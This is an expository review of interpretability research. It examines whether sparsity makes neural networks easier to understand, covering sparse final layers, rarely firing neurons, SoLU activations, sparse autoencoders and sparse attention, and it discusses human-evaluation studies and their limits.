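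Another of the team's experiments, this one on a standard ResNet-50, avoids the coverage problem by testing one feature at a time. Workers saw six photographs that strongly activated a feature, three from each of two classes, and said whether all six shared a visual pattern. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse layer than for the dense layer. Both layers use the same 2,048 features, so sparsity cannot have made any feature clearer, but it may have selected the clearer ones.

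The choice of photographs could also account for this result. The researchers picked pairs of classes that both gave substantial weight to the same feature. In a dense layer, almost any two classes may share such a feature, even classes as different as a xylophone and an ice lolly. In a sparse layer, two classes share a feature only if the penalty kept it for both, so they are more likely to look alike, which makes a common pattern easier to find. The naming result is therefore only modest evidence that the sparse layer's features are more readable. The simulation result is better evidence for the practical claim that someone with time to look at five features learns more from five in a sparse layer than from a random five in a dense one.

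### Why a dense layer's top features mislead

Explaining only the heaviest features of a dense final layer can leave out most of a class's score, because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose a class has five features with a weight of 1 and 2,000 with a weight of 0.05. If every feature has an activation of 1, the top five contribute 5 to the score and the rest contribute 100.

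The sentiment model is an extreme case. Using only the five features with the largest weights in its dense final layer gave 53.1% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Using only the remaining features gave 91.3%, almost the same as the full model. Someone who studied only those five features would have learned almost nothing about how the model decides. They might also have been confused, because the feature with the second-largest weight for positive sentiment responded to words with negative meanings.

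In the scene classifier, the ten most heavily weighted features in the dense layer were enough for full accuracy, but the model was almost as accurate without them. An explanation based on those ten would predict the model's answers but leave out the other features that could produce the same answers. When the researchers removed the ten most heavily weighted features from the sparse layer, accuracy fell to chance.

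A few top features usually summarise a sparse layer more reliably than a dense one. But for three of the twelve comment classifiers that Wong and colleagues tested, the five features with the largest weights in the sparse layer classified comments no better than chance.

### Finding biases and explaining errors

Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for faults. Toxic-BERT, which flags abusive comments, was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. The researchers made word clouds of the words that most activated each feature. Words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the clouds for the sparse layer's toxicity features, but 7.5% of those for the dense layer, even when the researchers included its ten most heavily weighted features.

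Debiased-BERT was meant to correct this bias, but in its sparse version, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity, which suggested that the bias had reversed. The researchers then added the word "christianity" to comments that the sparse version had correctly flagged as toxic, and it classified 74.4% of the altered comments as non-toxic. The original dense model classified 62.2% of the same altered comments as non-toxic, although it may have already misclassified some of the unaltered ones. Reading the sparse layer thus led the researchers to a probable fault in the original model.

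For sentiment, a program replaced one word in each sentence with a word of opposite effect from the same feature's word cloud. This reversed the sparse model's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense model's 52.2%. No people took part. Coverage also affects this comparison, because a single feature usually contributes a larger share of the total in a sparse layer.

The work on misclassified photographs did involve people. In the network trained on altered images, setting a single feature to zero corrected 26% of the sparse model's errors, or 5,673 photographs. Workers saw a sample of these photographs, with pictures of features but no class names. They said the feature behind the error matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. They said it matched better than the top feature for the correct class 60.1% of the time, compared with 10.6%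 for the random feature.

These workers could often see what had caused the model's mistake. However, the program had found the responsible feature by comparing the model's answer with the correct one, so the error was already known. The experiment tested whether people can understand a known error, which is easier than noticing one. It also didn't compare the sparse layer with a dense one.

### The features are still unexplained

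A sparse final layer shows which features the model adds up, but not how it computes them from the pixels. Wong and colleagues note that pictures of features from standard vision networks are often hard to interpret, so they used the other kind of network in the simulation test. The workers' success may therefore depend partly on that choice.

Even an extremely sparse layer can contain polysemantic features. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) examined a classifier that gives each class at most five features, all with equal weight. This limit is based on the working-memory argument for compactness. When they trained the classifier on a mixture of bird species and car models, it used many features for both birds and cars, which have almost nothing in common except colour.

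This method, unlike Wong and colleagues', keeps training the features after assigning them to classes. Training then rewards a feature for responding to any of its classes, so a feature can end up detecting one thing in birds and another in cars. On ImageNet, each feature is used for about 100 classes on average, and Norrenbrock and colleagues doubt that a person could find one concept equally important to all of them. Their fix, MonoQPM, splits each feature according to patterns of activity in earlier layers. It separated the birds from the cars perfectly, but they evaluated it mainly on the model's predictions and did not test whether people understood the new features better.

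Another approach is to decide in advance what the features should mean. A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether named concepts, such as "striped chest", are present in the image, and then predicts the class from those estimates. But the estimates can help predict the class even when the named concepts are irrelevant to it. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) points out that a large enough set of randomly chosen concepts can be nearly as accurate as a carefully chosen one, because the concept scores carry unintended information about the class. It proposes limiting the number of concepts with nonzero weights for each class.

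De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that using few concepts per prediction did not solve the problem in VLG-CBM itself. They replaced its concepts with random words, and it still identified birds almost as accurately as an unrestricted network, using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. A person reading this model would see a very short explanation made of meaningless words. VLG-CBM labels a concept as present only in images of the classes it belongs to, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the class. When they instead labelled every concept across all the images, accuracy dropped substantially.

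### Later tests with people

In *Clarity* (2026), Panousis and Marcos tested whether people trust sparse explanations more. Fifty participants each looked at 30 images with the concepts a model had used, and judged whether its classification was right. The researchers averaged these judgements into a trust score for each model. Trust was moderately correlated with sparsity, measured as the share of concepts inactive on an image (r = 0.63, p = 0.09). It was much more closely correlated with precision, the share of active concepts that were present in the image (r = 0.94).

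Judging from the p-values, these correlations rest on only eight models, so the figure for sparsity is very uncertain, and trust is not the same as understanding. The models also show that sparsity is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. Two of Panousis and Marcos's bird classifiers were each about 70% accurate and used 12 to 14 of 312 concepts per image, but 53% of the active concepts were correct in one and only 20% in the other.

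*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short list of concepts helps people make decisions. Its 705 participants either sorted legitimate emails from fraudulent ones or told two species of sparrow apart. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, and others saw both the answer and the model's six concepts. One group that saw the concepts could also change them and watch the answer update.

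| Help from the model | Emails sorted correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Showing people concepts along with the model's answer made no significant difference to their overall accuracy in either task. On emails the model got wrong, however, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer (p = 0.047). On sparrows the model got wrong, there was no significant difference between these groups.

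About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than that of people who saw only the answer, but those who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. To keep the task manageable, the researchers showed six concepts to everyone who saw any, so the study did not test whether people would have done worse with sixty.

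## Neurons that fire rarely

A sparse final layer limits how many features contribute to an answer but leaves the features unchanged. Another hope is that neurons that fire rarely are easier to understand. A neuron that fires on few inputs may respond to something specific, such as a dog's ear, whereas one that is active on half of all photographs probably responds to something vague or to several things at once. If so, researchers could find neurons that people can understand by counting how often each one fires, or produce more of them by training networks in which few neurons fire strongly at the same time.

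These two forms of sparsity have the same average. If an average of 5% of a layer's neurons are active on each input, the average neuron is active on 5% of inputs. Individual neurons can differ greatly from this average, so a network may contain both neurons that fire rarely and neurons that fire often. One team tested with human participants whether rarely active neurons in trained image classifiers are easier to understand. Another team trained language models to concentrate their activity and then rated the neurons.

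### Choosing between two photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied nine image classifiers. Most were convolutional networks, whose units are channels. A channel responds to the same pattern at every position in an image and produces a grid of activations, called an activation map. The researchers averaged this map to get the unit's response to the image.

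Workers on Mechanical Turk saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between the two sets, and workers chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Workers weren't told what the unit detected and had to work out a pattern from the references, so the task tests simulatability for a single component.

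More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. In the basic design, 30 people judged each of 84 randomly chosen units per model. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every model. Accuracy for GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, was at least as high as for ConvNeXt, which has 13 times as many parameters. Synthetic reference images, of the kind Wong and colleagues used, helped less than photographs in every model where the team tried them.

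The 80% figure applies to the easiest version of the task, in which both new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. For two models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Even this small change made accuracy drop sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units people found easy in the first version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. People had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, which is only a small part of what it does.

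### Rare firing and human accuracy

Zimmermann and colleagues then checked whether a unit's pattern of activity predicted how well people did on it. They used two measures of rare firing. One is the share of positions in the activation map that are zero or negative, averaged over a large set of photographs. The other is the share of photographs on which the whole map is zero or negative. They also measured the map's local contrast, on the theory that a response concentrated in one place is easier to spot. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with human accuracy, where 1 would mean that both rank the units in the same order.

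| Model | Inactive positions | Inactive photographs | Local contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | −0.13 | 0.13 | −0.17 |
| DenseNet | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.11 |
| ResNet | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| ResNet trained on altered images | 0.00 | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| ResNet trained on captioned images | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| WideResNet | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Vision transformer | 0.22 | 0.19 | – |
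| Vision transformer trained on captioned images | 0.11 | 0.17 | – |

The researchers concluded that neither rare firing nor contrast had a meaningful relationship with accuracy. This seems right for contrast, since most of the correlations are slightly negative, but a little too strong for rare firing. Eight of the nine correlations in the middle column are positive, with an average of about 0.18, and three of them are statistically significant. Units that stay silent on many photographs seem slightly easier to understand, but the relationship is too weak to help much in picking out readable units.

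Layer depth may explain even the largest correlation, 0.40. That correlation comes from the ResNet trained on captioned images, where people also did clearly better on units in later layers. If those units also fire more rarely, the correlation could appear even if rare firing doesn't make units easier to understand.

### What 84 units per model can rule out

The team chose the number of units to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two models, but 84 units is a small sample for correlations within a model. A correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be significant at the usual level, and a measured value of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.12 to 0.31. The scores are also noisy because each depends on 30 right-or-wrong answers. A unit that people would get right 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 73% or 87%.

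This noise can hide a weak relationship, but it could hardly make a strong one look as weak as those in the table. A later analysis of the same data estimated that even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.82 with the human scores. The study therefore rules out rare firing as a good guide to which units people understand in this task, but it does not rule out a modest effect.

It provides less evidence on whether sparser models are easier to understand, because the models' average scores were so close that there was little difference for sparsity, or anything else, to explain. The models may be equally readable, or the easy task may not be sensitive enough to tell them apart.

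Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a further problem with the task, that people can solve it by elimination. If the least activating references and one of the new photographs all show corn, the other photograph must be the answer, whatever the unit detects. To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. The ResNet had scored higher in the original study, 83% against 80%, but the vision transformer's score is further above its new baseline.

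Elimination also weakens the test of rare firing, because someone who has only worked out what a unit doesn't respond to gets the same credit as someone who knows what it detects. There is no reason to expect rare firing to help people rule things out.

### Concentrated features in six newer models

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people couldn't solve by elimination. People saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

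The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers. Each autoencoder kept 38 features active per image patch, so all six were equally sparse by L0. Yet people understood some autoencoders' features better than others, with median clicking scores ranging from 71 to 86 on a scale where 50 is chance.

What did go with understanding was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated within the image. For a heatmap with n pixels, the researchers calculated

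concentration = (√n − L1 / L2) / (√n − 1)

where L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The result is 0 for a uniform heatmap and 1 when a single pixel holds everything. Across the six models, average concentration had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy in clicking. It also had correlations of 0.99 with how well people's descriptions matched the feature's images and 0.82 with how far different people's descriptions agreed.

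This result may not contradict the earlier one for local contrast, because the comparisons are different. Zimmermann and colleagues compared units within each model, whereas Colin and colleagues compared the averages of six models, using a different measure and features from autoencoders instead of raw units. Six models is also a very small sample, and the one with the most concentrated features may differ from the others in many ways. Colin and colleagues caution that they cannot separate concentration from other properties that vary with it. Their result is a good reason to test concentration feature by feature, and to train otherwise identical models with and without pressure towards it.

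In this study, people's confidence was a poor measure of how well they understood a model's features. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose vision model, but these had the lowest scores for clicking and for agreement between descriptions.

### Replacing the participants with a program

The 2023 study cost about $12,000, and testing every unit in GoogLeNet alone would have cost about twice as much. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice task with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new photographs, the program calculates

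lean = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak ones

It then converts the difference between the two leans into a probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 tasks.

This score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on the units from the 2023 study, close to the ceiling of 0.82. The researchers also used it to pick untested units from each of two networks, 42 with very high scores and 42 with very low scores. As predicted, 236 new participants did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring ones. The similarity of the images that activate a unit most strongly thus predicts people's success at this task far better than how rarely the unit fires.

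Because the team had no participants to pay, it could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate classifiers tended to score lower. The team also trained sparse autoencoders on one layer of a ResNet-50, varying how strongly they were pushed towards sparsity. The layer's own units averaged 0.854.

| Active features (L0) | Average score |
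|---|---|
| 233 | 0.892 |
| 138 | 0.908 |
| 99 | 0.916 |
| 75 | 0.915 |
| 60 | 0.919 |
| 49 | 0.918 |
| 41 | 0.922 |
| 35 | 0.918 |

Reducing L0 from 233 to 99 raised the score a little, and cutting L0 by another two thirds made almost no difference. In a layer of GoogLeNet whose units already scored 0.912, autoencoders brought no clear benefit. Sparsity in the weights may not help on this test either. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) applied the same score to networks with some of their weights removed, and found a correlation of 0.092 between the share removed and the score.

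A unit can score highly without doing anything meaningful. A ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its score peaked after a single pass through the training images, when it was still a poor classifier. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel warn that optimising the score may produce models that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

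### Training strong activations to suppress weak ones

The SoLU experiment changed the network instead of searching through a finished one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They wanted language models to give each concept its own neuron, with less superposition. In an ordinary MLP layer, a neuron's output depends only on that neuron's own input. They replaced the usual function with

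SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Softmax, which attention heads also use, raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the total, giving positive shares that add up to one. SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its share, so a large input shrinks the others:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
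| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

A concept with its own neuron keeps almost all of its size. A concept spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its size, and one spread over a thousand would lose nearly all of it. SoLU therefore concentrates activity without setting any neuron's output to exactly zero. In the last row, the entropy-based count falls from 3.3 to 2.1, while L0 stays at 4.

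On its own, SoLU made the models much worse. They performed like ordinary models that were 30% to 50% smaller, as one would expect if superposition had been useful to them. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the list and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the numbers are:

f(x) = LayerNorm(x × softmax(x))

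With this addition, SoLU models of every size up to about 50 billion parameters performed as well as ordinary models whose size was within 5% of their own.

### What the raters could recognise

Some of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes looking for a pattern in about 20 passages that strongly activated it, with the words that activated it highlighted. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes.

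In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. With 60 neurons from each model, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

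SoLU may not account for all of the gain in smaller models. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but an ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the other two. This score is also based on 60 neurons, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from concentrating activity.

The ratings were quick impressions from a few specialists who had designed the method, though the blinding protected against bias towards it. The passages rarely showed the supposed pattern where the neuron did not fire, so a rater could have concluded that a neuron detected all music when it responded only to some of it.

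The evidence is better for some neurons. One neuron in the one-layer model was active on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. In a model this small, researchers can read a neuron's effect on the next token directly from its weights. This neuron made random-looking strings of mixed upper- and lowercase letters more likely and common English words less likely, as expected of a base64 neuron. The team also found neurons that responded to "die" only in German, only in Dutch or only in Afrikaans. These were in early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress.

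### Features that normalisation brings back

The extra normalisation also lets the model get around SoLU. Suppose four neurons receive the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) on one token and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) on another.

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| After SoLU | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | (0.18, −0.07, 0.18, −0.07) |
| Standard deviation after SoLU | 0.94 | 0.125 |
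| After normalisation | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

After SoLU, the second token's activations look negligible, with a spread about 7.5 times smaller than the first token's. Normalisation then makes the two lists of activations identical, so they have the same effect on the rest of the model. The raters read the activations from before normalisation, where the first neuron appears strongly active on the first token and almost inactive on the second.

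The same principle holds for a layer of any size, although four neurons with only two different values are an extreme case. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and normalisation cancels any factor that all the neurons share. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would therefore behave identically if the layer computed x × eˣ, without the division. The division only changes which tokens look important to someone reading one neuron at a time. A large input still outweighs a small one on the same token, which does push the model towards giving concepts their own neurons. But when no neuron has a large input, normalisation scales a pattern spread faintly over many neurons back up to full strength.

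Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models used this route to keep many features in superposition. One of them took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about a thousand passages by whether they matched that description. When the neuron was only weakly active, unrelated passages were much more common after normalisation than before. The check was informal, since the sorting was not blind and covered only one neuron. But it fits the finding that the models recovered their performance once normalisation let small activations have an effect again.

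The readable neurons are real, but the other features may be harder to find than in an ordinary model. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood everything. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand more features. In a note added later, they became more pessimistic about their rating method. A neuron's strongest activations show only what it means when it is strongly active, and they are an especially poor guide to its weaker activations once training has pushed the strong ones to look clean.

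### Selecting neurons and training them

The weak correlations in the vision models are compatible with the gain from SoLU, because the vision study ranked units within finished networks, whereas SoLU changed the training. A proxy can be useful for ranking units but not for guiding training, or the reverse.

Both human tests relied mainly on strong activations. In the vision study, this probably made units of all kinds look easier to understand than they are. In the SoLU study, it favoured the new design, because the features that did not get their own neurons were in the weak activations that raters never saw. The count of readable neurons therefore reflected SoLU's benefit but not this drawback.

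Anthropic's researchers later pushed harder for sparsity by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*). This rules out superposition, since no concept can be spread over several neurons, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four concepts, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time, and otherwise three tokens are equally likely. Its average loss, the penalty that training minimises, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron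 that responds to two concepts, even though it fires twice as often and is harder to label.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change to the architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic, but partial improvement is possible. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in a small model trained with few of them active had an average autointerp score of 0.866, compared with 0.565 in an ordinary model. Bricken and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. An autoencoder learns to minimise the squared error of its reconstruction instead of the next-token loss, so mixing two concepts in one feature need not help it.

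## Attention concentrated on a few words

Attention weights are attached to words that anyone can read, whereas somebody has to work out what a neuron responds to. If a model puts most of its weight on two words of a film review, a reader may conclude that those words produced the model's output. Some researchers have therefore tried to concentrate attention on fewer words, assuming that a shorter list makes a better explanation.

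### From scores to weights

Suppose a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative gives the words "never gets dull" the scores 1.0, 0.1 and 1.5. Softmax gives every word some weight, however small. An alternative called sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero. The amount, here 0.75, is the one that makes the weights add up to one.

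| | never | gets | dull | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | – |
| Softmax weight | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Sparsemax weight | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.51 |

Sparsemax drops "gets" altogether. Someone reading its weights would think that the model relied mainly on "dull", and might expect a negative verdict.

However, the weights apply to internal states, not to the words themselves. Earlier parts of the network compute one state for each word from the surrounding text, so the state at "dull" may already contain the information that "never" came before it. If half of that state came from "never", and the state at "never" came only from that word, then "never" would supply 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.63, of what the attention passes on, although its own weight is only 0.25. Sparse attention therefore shows exactly which states the model used, but not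 which words the information in those states came from, which is what a reader wants to know.

### How many words each state mixes

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured this mixing in classifiers for three datasets. IMDb and SST contain film reviews, and 20News contains posts from online discussion groups on two topics. Some classifiers were recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time in both directions, and the others were small two-layer transformers. For each internal state, the researchers calculated how much its size would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly. They took the normalised entropy of these influences, which is low when a few words have most of the influence.

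| Classifier | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a text of 200 words, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to about 45 equally influential words, and even 0.46 corresponds to about 11. In Meister and colleagues' experiments, sparsemax lowered the entropy a little in five of the six comparisons, but it came nowhere near tying each state to one word. These results don't support their suggestion that sparse attention may encourage more mixing.

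A network can also move information to the positions that receive attention. The researchers trained classifiers whose attention differed as much as possible from that of an existing one. The recurrent model's accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76% when they kept the rest of the network fixed, but stayed at 90% when they trained a whole new network. A concentrated pattern may therefore reflect where the network happened to store its information.

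The paper contradicts itself on whether sparse attention makes the decision depend on fewer words, whichever states carry them. The researchers used a version of sparsemax with an adjustable setting, where larger values make attention sparser. They write that the entropy of the words' importance rises as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report between the setting and the entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that it falls. The published version by Meister and colleagues contains the same contradiction, so the direction is unsettled. Entropy was high throughout, however, so sparse attention never narrowed the decision down to a few words.

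Finally, they checked whether the words with the most attention were also the most important. The table gives the average rank correlation of attention with the importance of the words and with the importance of the internal states.

| Classifier | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | States, softmax | States, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent, 20News | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
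| Recurrent, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On IMDb, attention weights tended to agree less with the importance of the words as Meister and colleagues made attention sparser. The results on the other datasets are less clear. They also measured importance by deleting one word at a time, and across both methods sparsemax agreed with word importance less than softmax did in seven comparisons and more in five. Agreement with the importance of the states mostly rose with sparsity, but in the recurrent models this is partly automatic, because a state with zero weight contributes nothing and so has zero importance.

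The study had no human participants, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge that their importance measures are not a ground truth. They conclude that, without further evidence, nobody should assume sparse attention aids interpretation. The results support this conclusion better than the stronger suggestion that sparsity makes attention a worse guide.

### Guessing the verdict from five words

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test, which did include people. They tested simulatability by showing a reader only the few words in a text that received the most attention and having the reader guess the classifier's answer. The reader was either a simple program or a person.

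When the program was the reader, sparse attention did slightly better on most datasets. For the human test, two annotators each judged 200 examples from IMDb and 200 from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The annotators saw the chosen words in a shuffled cloud, and for SNLI they also saw the whole second sentence. The table shows how often readers correctly guessed the classifier's answer. "Entmax" is a compromise between softmax and sparsemax.

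| Words shown | IMDb, people | IMDb, program | SNLI, people | SNLI, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 or 4, softmax | 89.3% | 93.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Top 5 or 4, entmax | 89.3% | 92.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Top 5 or 4, sparsemax | 89.0% | 89.5% | 68.3% | 88.0% |
| All with nonzero weight, sparsemax | 87.8% | 92.5% | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Chosen by a trained explainer | 96.8% | 98.5% | 58.0% | 93.5% |

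Sparse attention gave people no clear advantage. On SNLI, the program's success rate was 76.5% with softmax and 88.0% with sparsemax, while people's was slightly lower with sparsemax. Treviso and Martins caution that success rates are comparable only for the same classifier, and each type of attention was used in a different classifier. There were also only two annotators, so a difference of a few points means little.

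The last row of the table shows that explanations that work for a program may not work for people. Treviso and Martins trained an explainer together with the program, rewarding the pair when the program guessed correctly. On IMDb, the explainer chose fewer than three words on average, and people did better with these than with anything else. On SNLI, the program guessed correctly 93.5% of the time but people only 58.0%, even though the researchers had banned common function words and taken other steps to keep the pair from developing a private code.

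People could have scored well on IMDb even if the classifier hadn't used the words they saw, because anyone shown the word "awful" will guess that the verdict was negative. The two studies are compatible because a few words can be enough to predict a model's answer without accurately explaining how the model reached it.

### Closing most of the connections

In a recurrent classifier, the network has already mixed the words by the time attention reads them. In a transformer, tokens exchange information only through attention, so sparse attention in every layer limits the mixing itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to finished language models by training them further. They gave every connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and trained the model to

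minimise the expected number of open gates, while keeping the prediction loss at or below a target

A closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. The training procedure reduces the pressure towards sparsity when the loss is above the target and increases it when the loss is below.

GPT-2 (124 million parameters) kept only 0.22% of its connections, far fewer than one per token in each head, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

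Sparse attention left researchers fewer heads and connections to inspect. In one task, GPT-2 had to finish repeating a string of letters. It took 61 heads in the original model to account for 90% of the preference for the correct letter, and 9 in the sparse one. Those nine also had cleaner patterns, with each token attending to one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across several tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections, though circuit size is itself only a measure of compactness.

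A toy transformer that adds two-digit numbers is better evidence that concentrated attention is easier to understand. With ordinary training, the model spread its attention over all the positions. With a penalty on connections, its attention followed a method that readers can recognise from school. It attended first to the two digits it had to add, and then to the carry only when there was one.

Draye and colleagues did not test whether other people found the sparse models easier to understand, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. A connection shows where information went, but researchers still have to find out what it was. The simpler mechanism was also found in a retrained model. Its training kept its outputs close to the original's, but the original may reach the same outputs by another route. Barez and colleagues list the need for this extra training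 as the method's main limitation.

Attention can also become concentrated without any pressure towards sparsity, because a model has learned what to attend to. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on strings of 16 binary digits. Each digit of the answer depended on whether the sum of three particular input digits was odd or even, so the researchers knew where the model should attend. The model's error on one of the answer digits dropped suddenly between training steps 2,500 and 3,000. The entropy of two heads fell at the same time, as their attention shifted from nearly uniform to concentrated on the correct positions for that digit.

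Here entropy did fall when a pattern that people could recognise appeared, but the researchers could recognise it because they had designed the task. They also studied ordinary language models. Before one model learned to complete a sentence with the right name, one of its heads gave substantial weight to "John", and afterwards it gave most of its weight to the correct name, "Mary". A head focused on the wrong name could have the same entropy as one focused on the right name. When Baherwani and colleagues searched these models for the heads that mattered most, they had to discard many that increasingly attended to the first token, whatever the text was about.

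### Attention sinks

Those discarded heads are called attention sinks, though the term strictly refers to the token that receives the weight. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head can't give every token zero weight, even when none is relevant. During training, many heads come to put the surplus on the first token, which is often a marker that only indicates the start of the text. A head takes information from a token as a list of numbers called a value vector. When a sink's value vector is close to zero, as it often is, the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation.

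Sinks are common. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token frequently receives the most attention in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite a 15-billion-parameter model that gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. A gate that let heads output nothing cut the average to 4.8%, although Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect in their own very small models. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), some heads kept using the first token even after the developers added a dedicated place for surplus weight.

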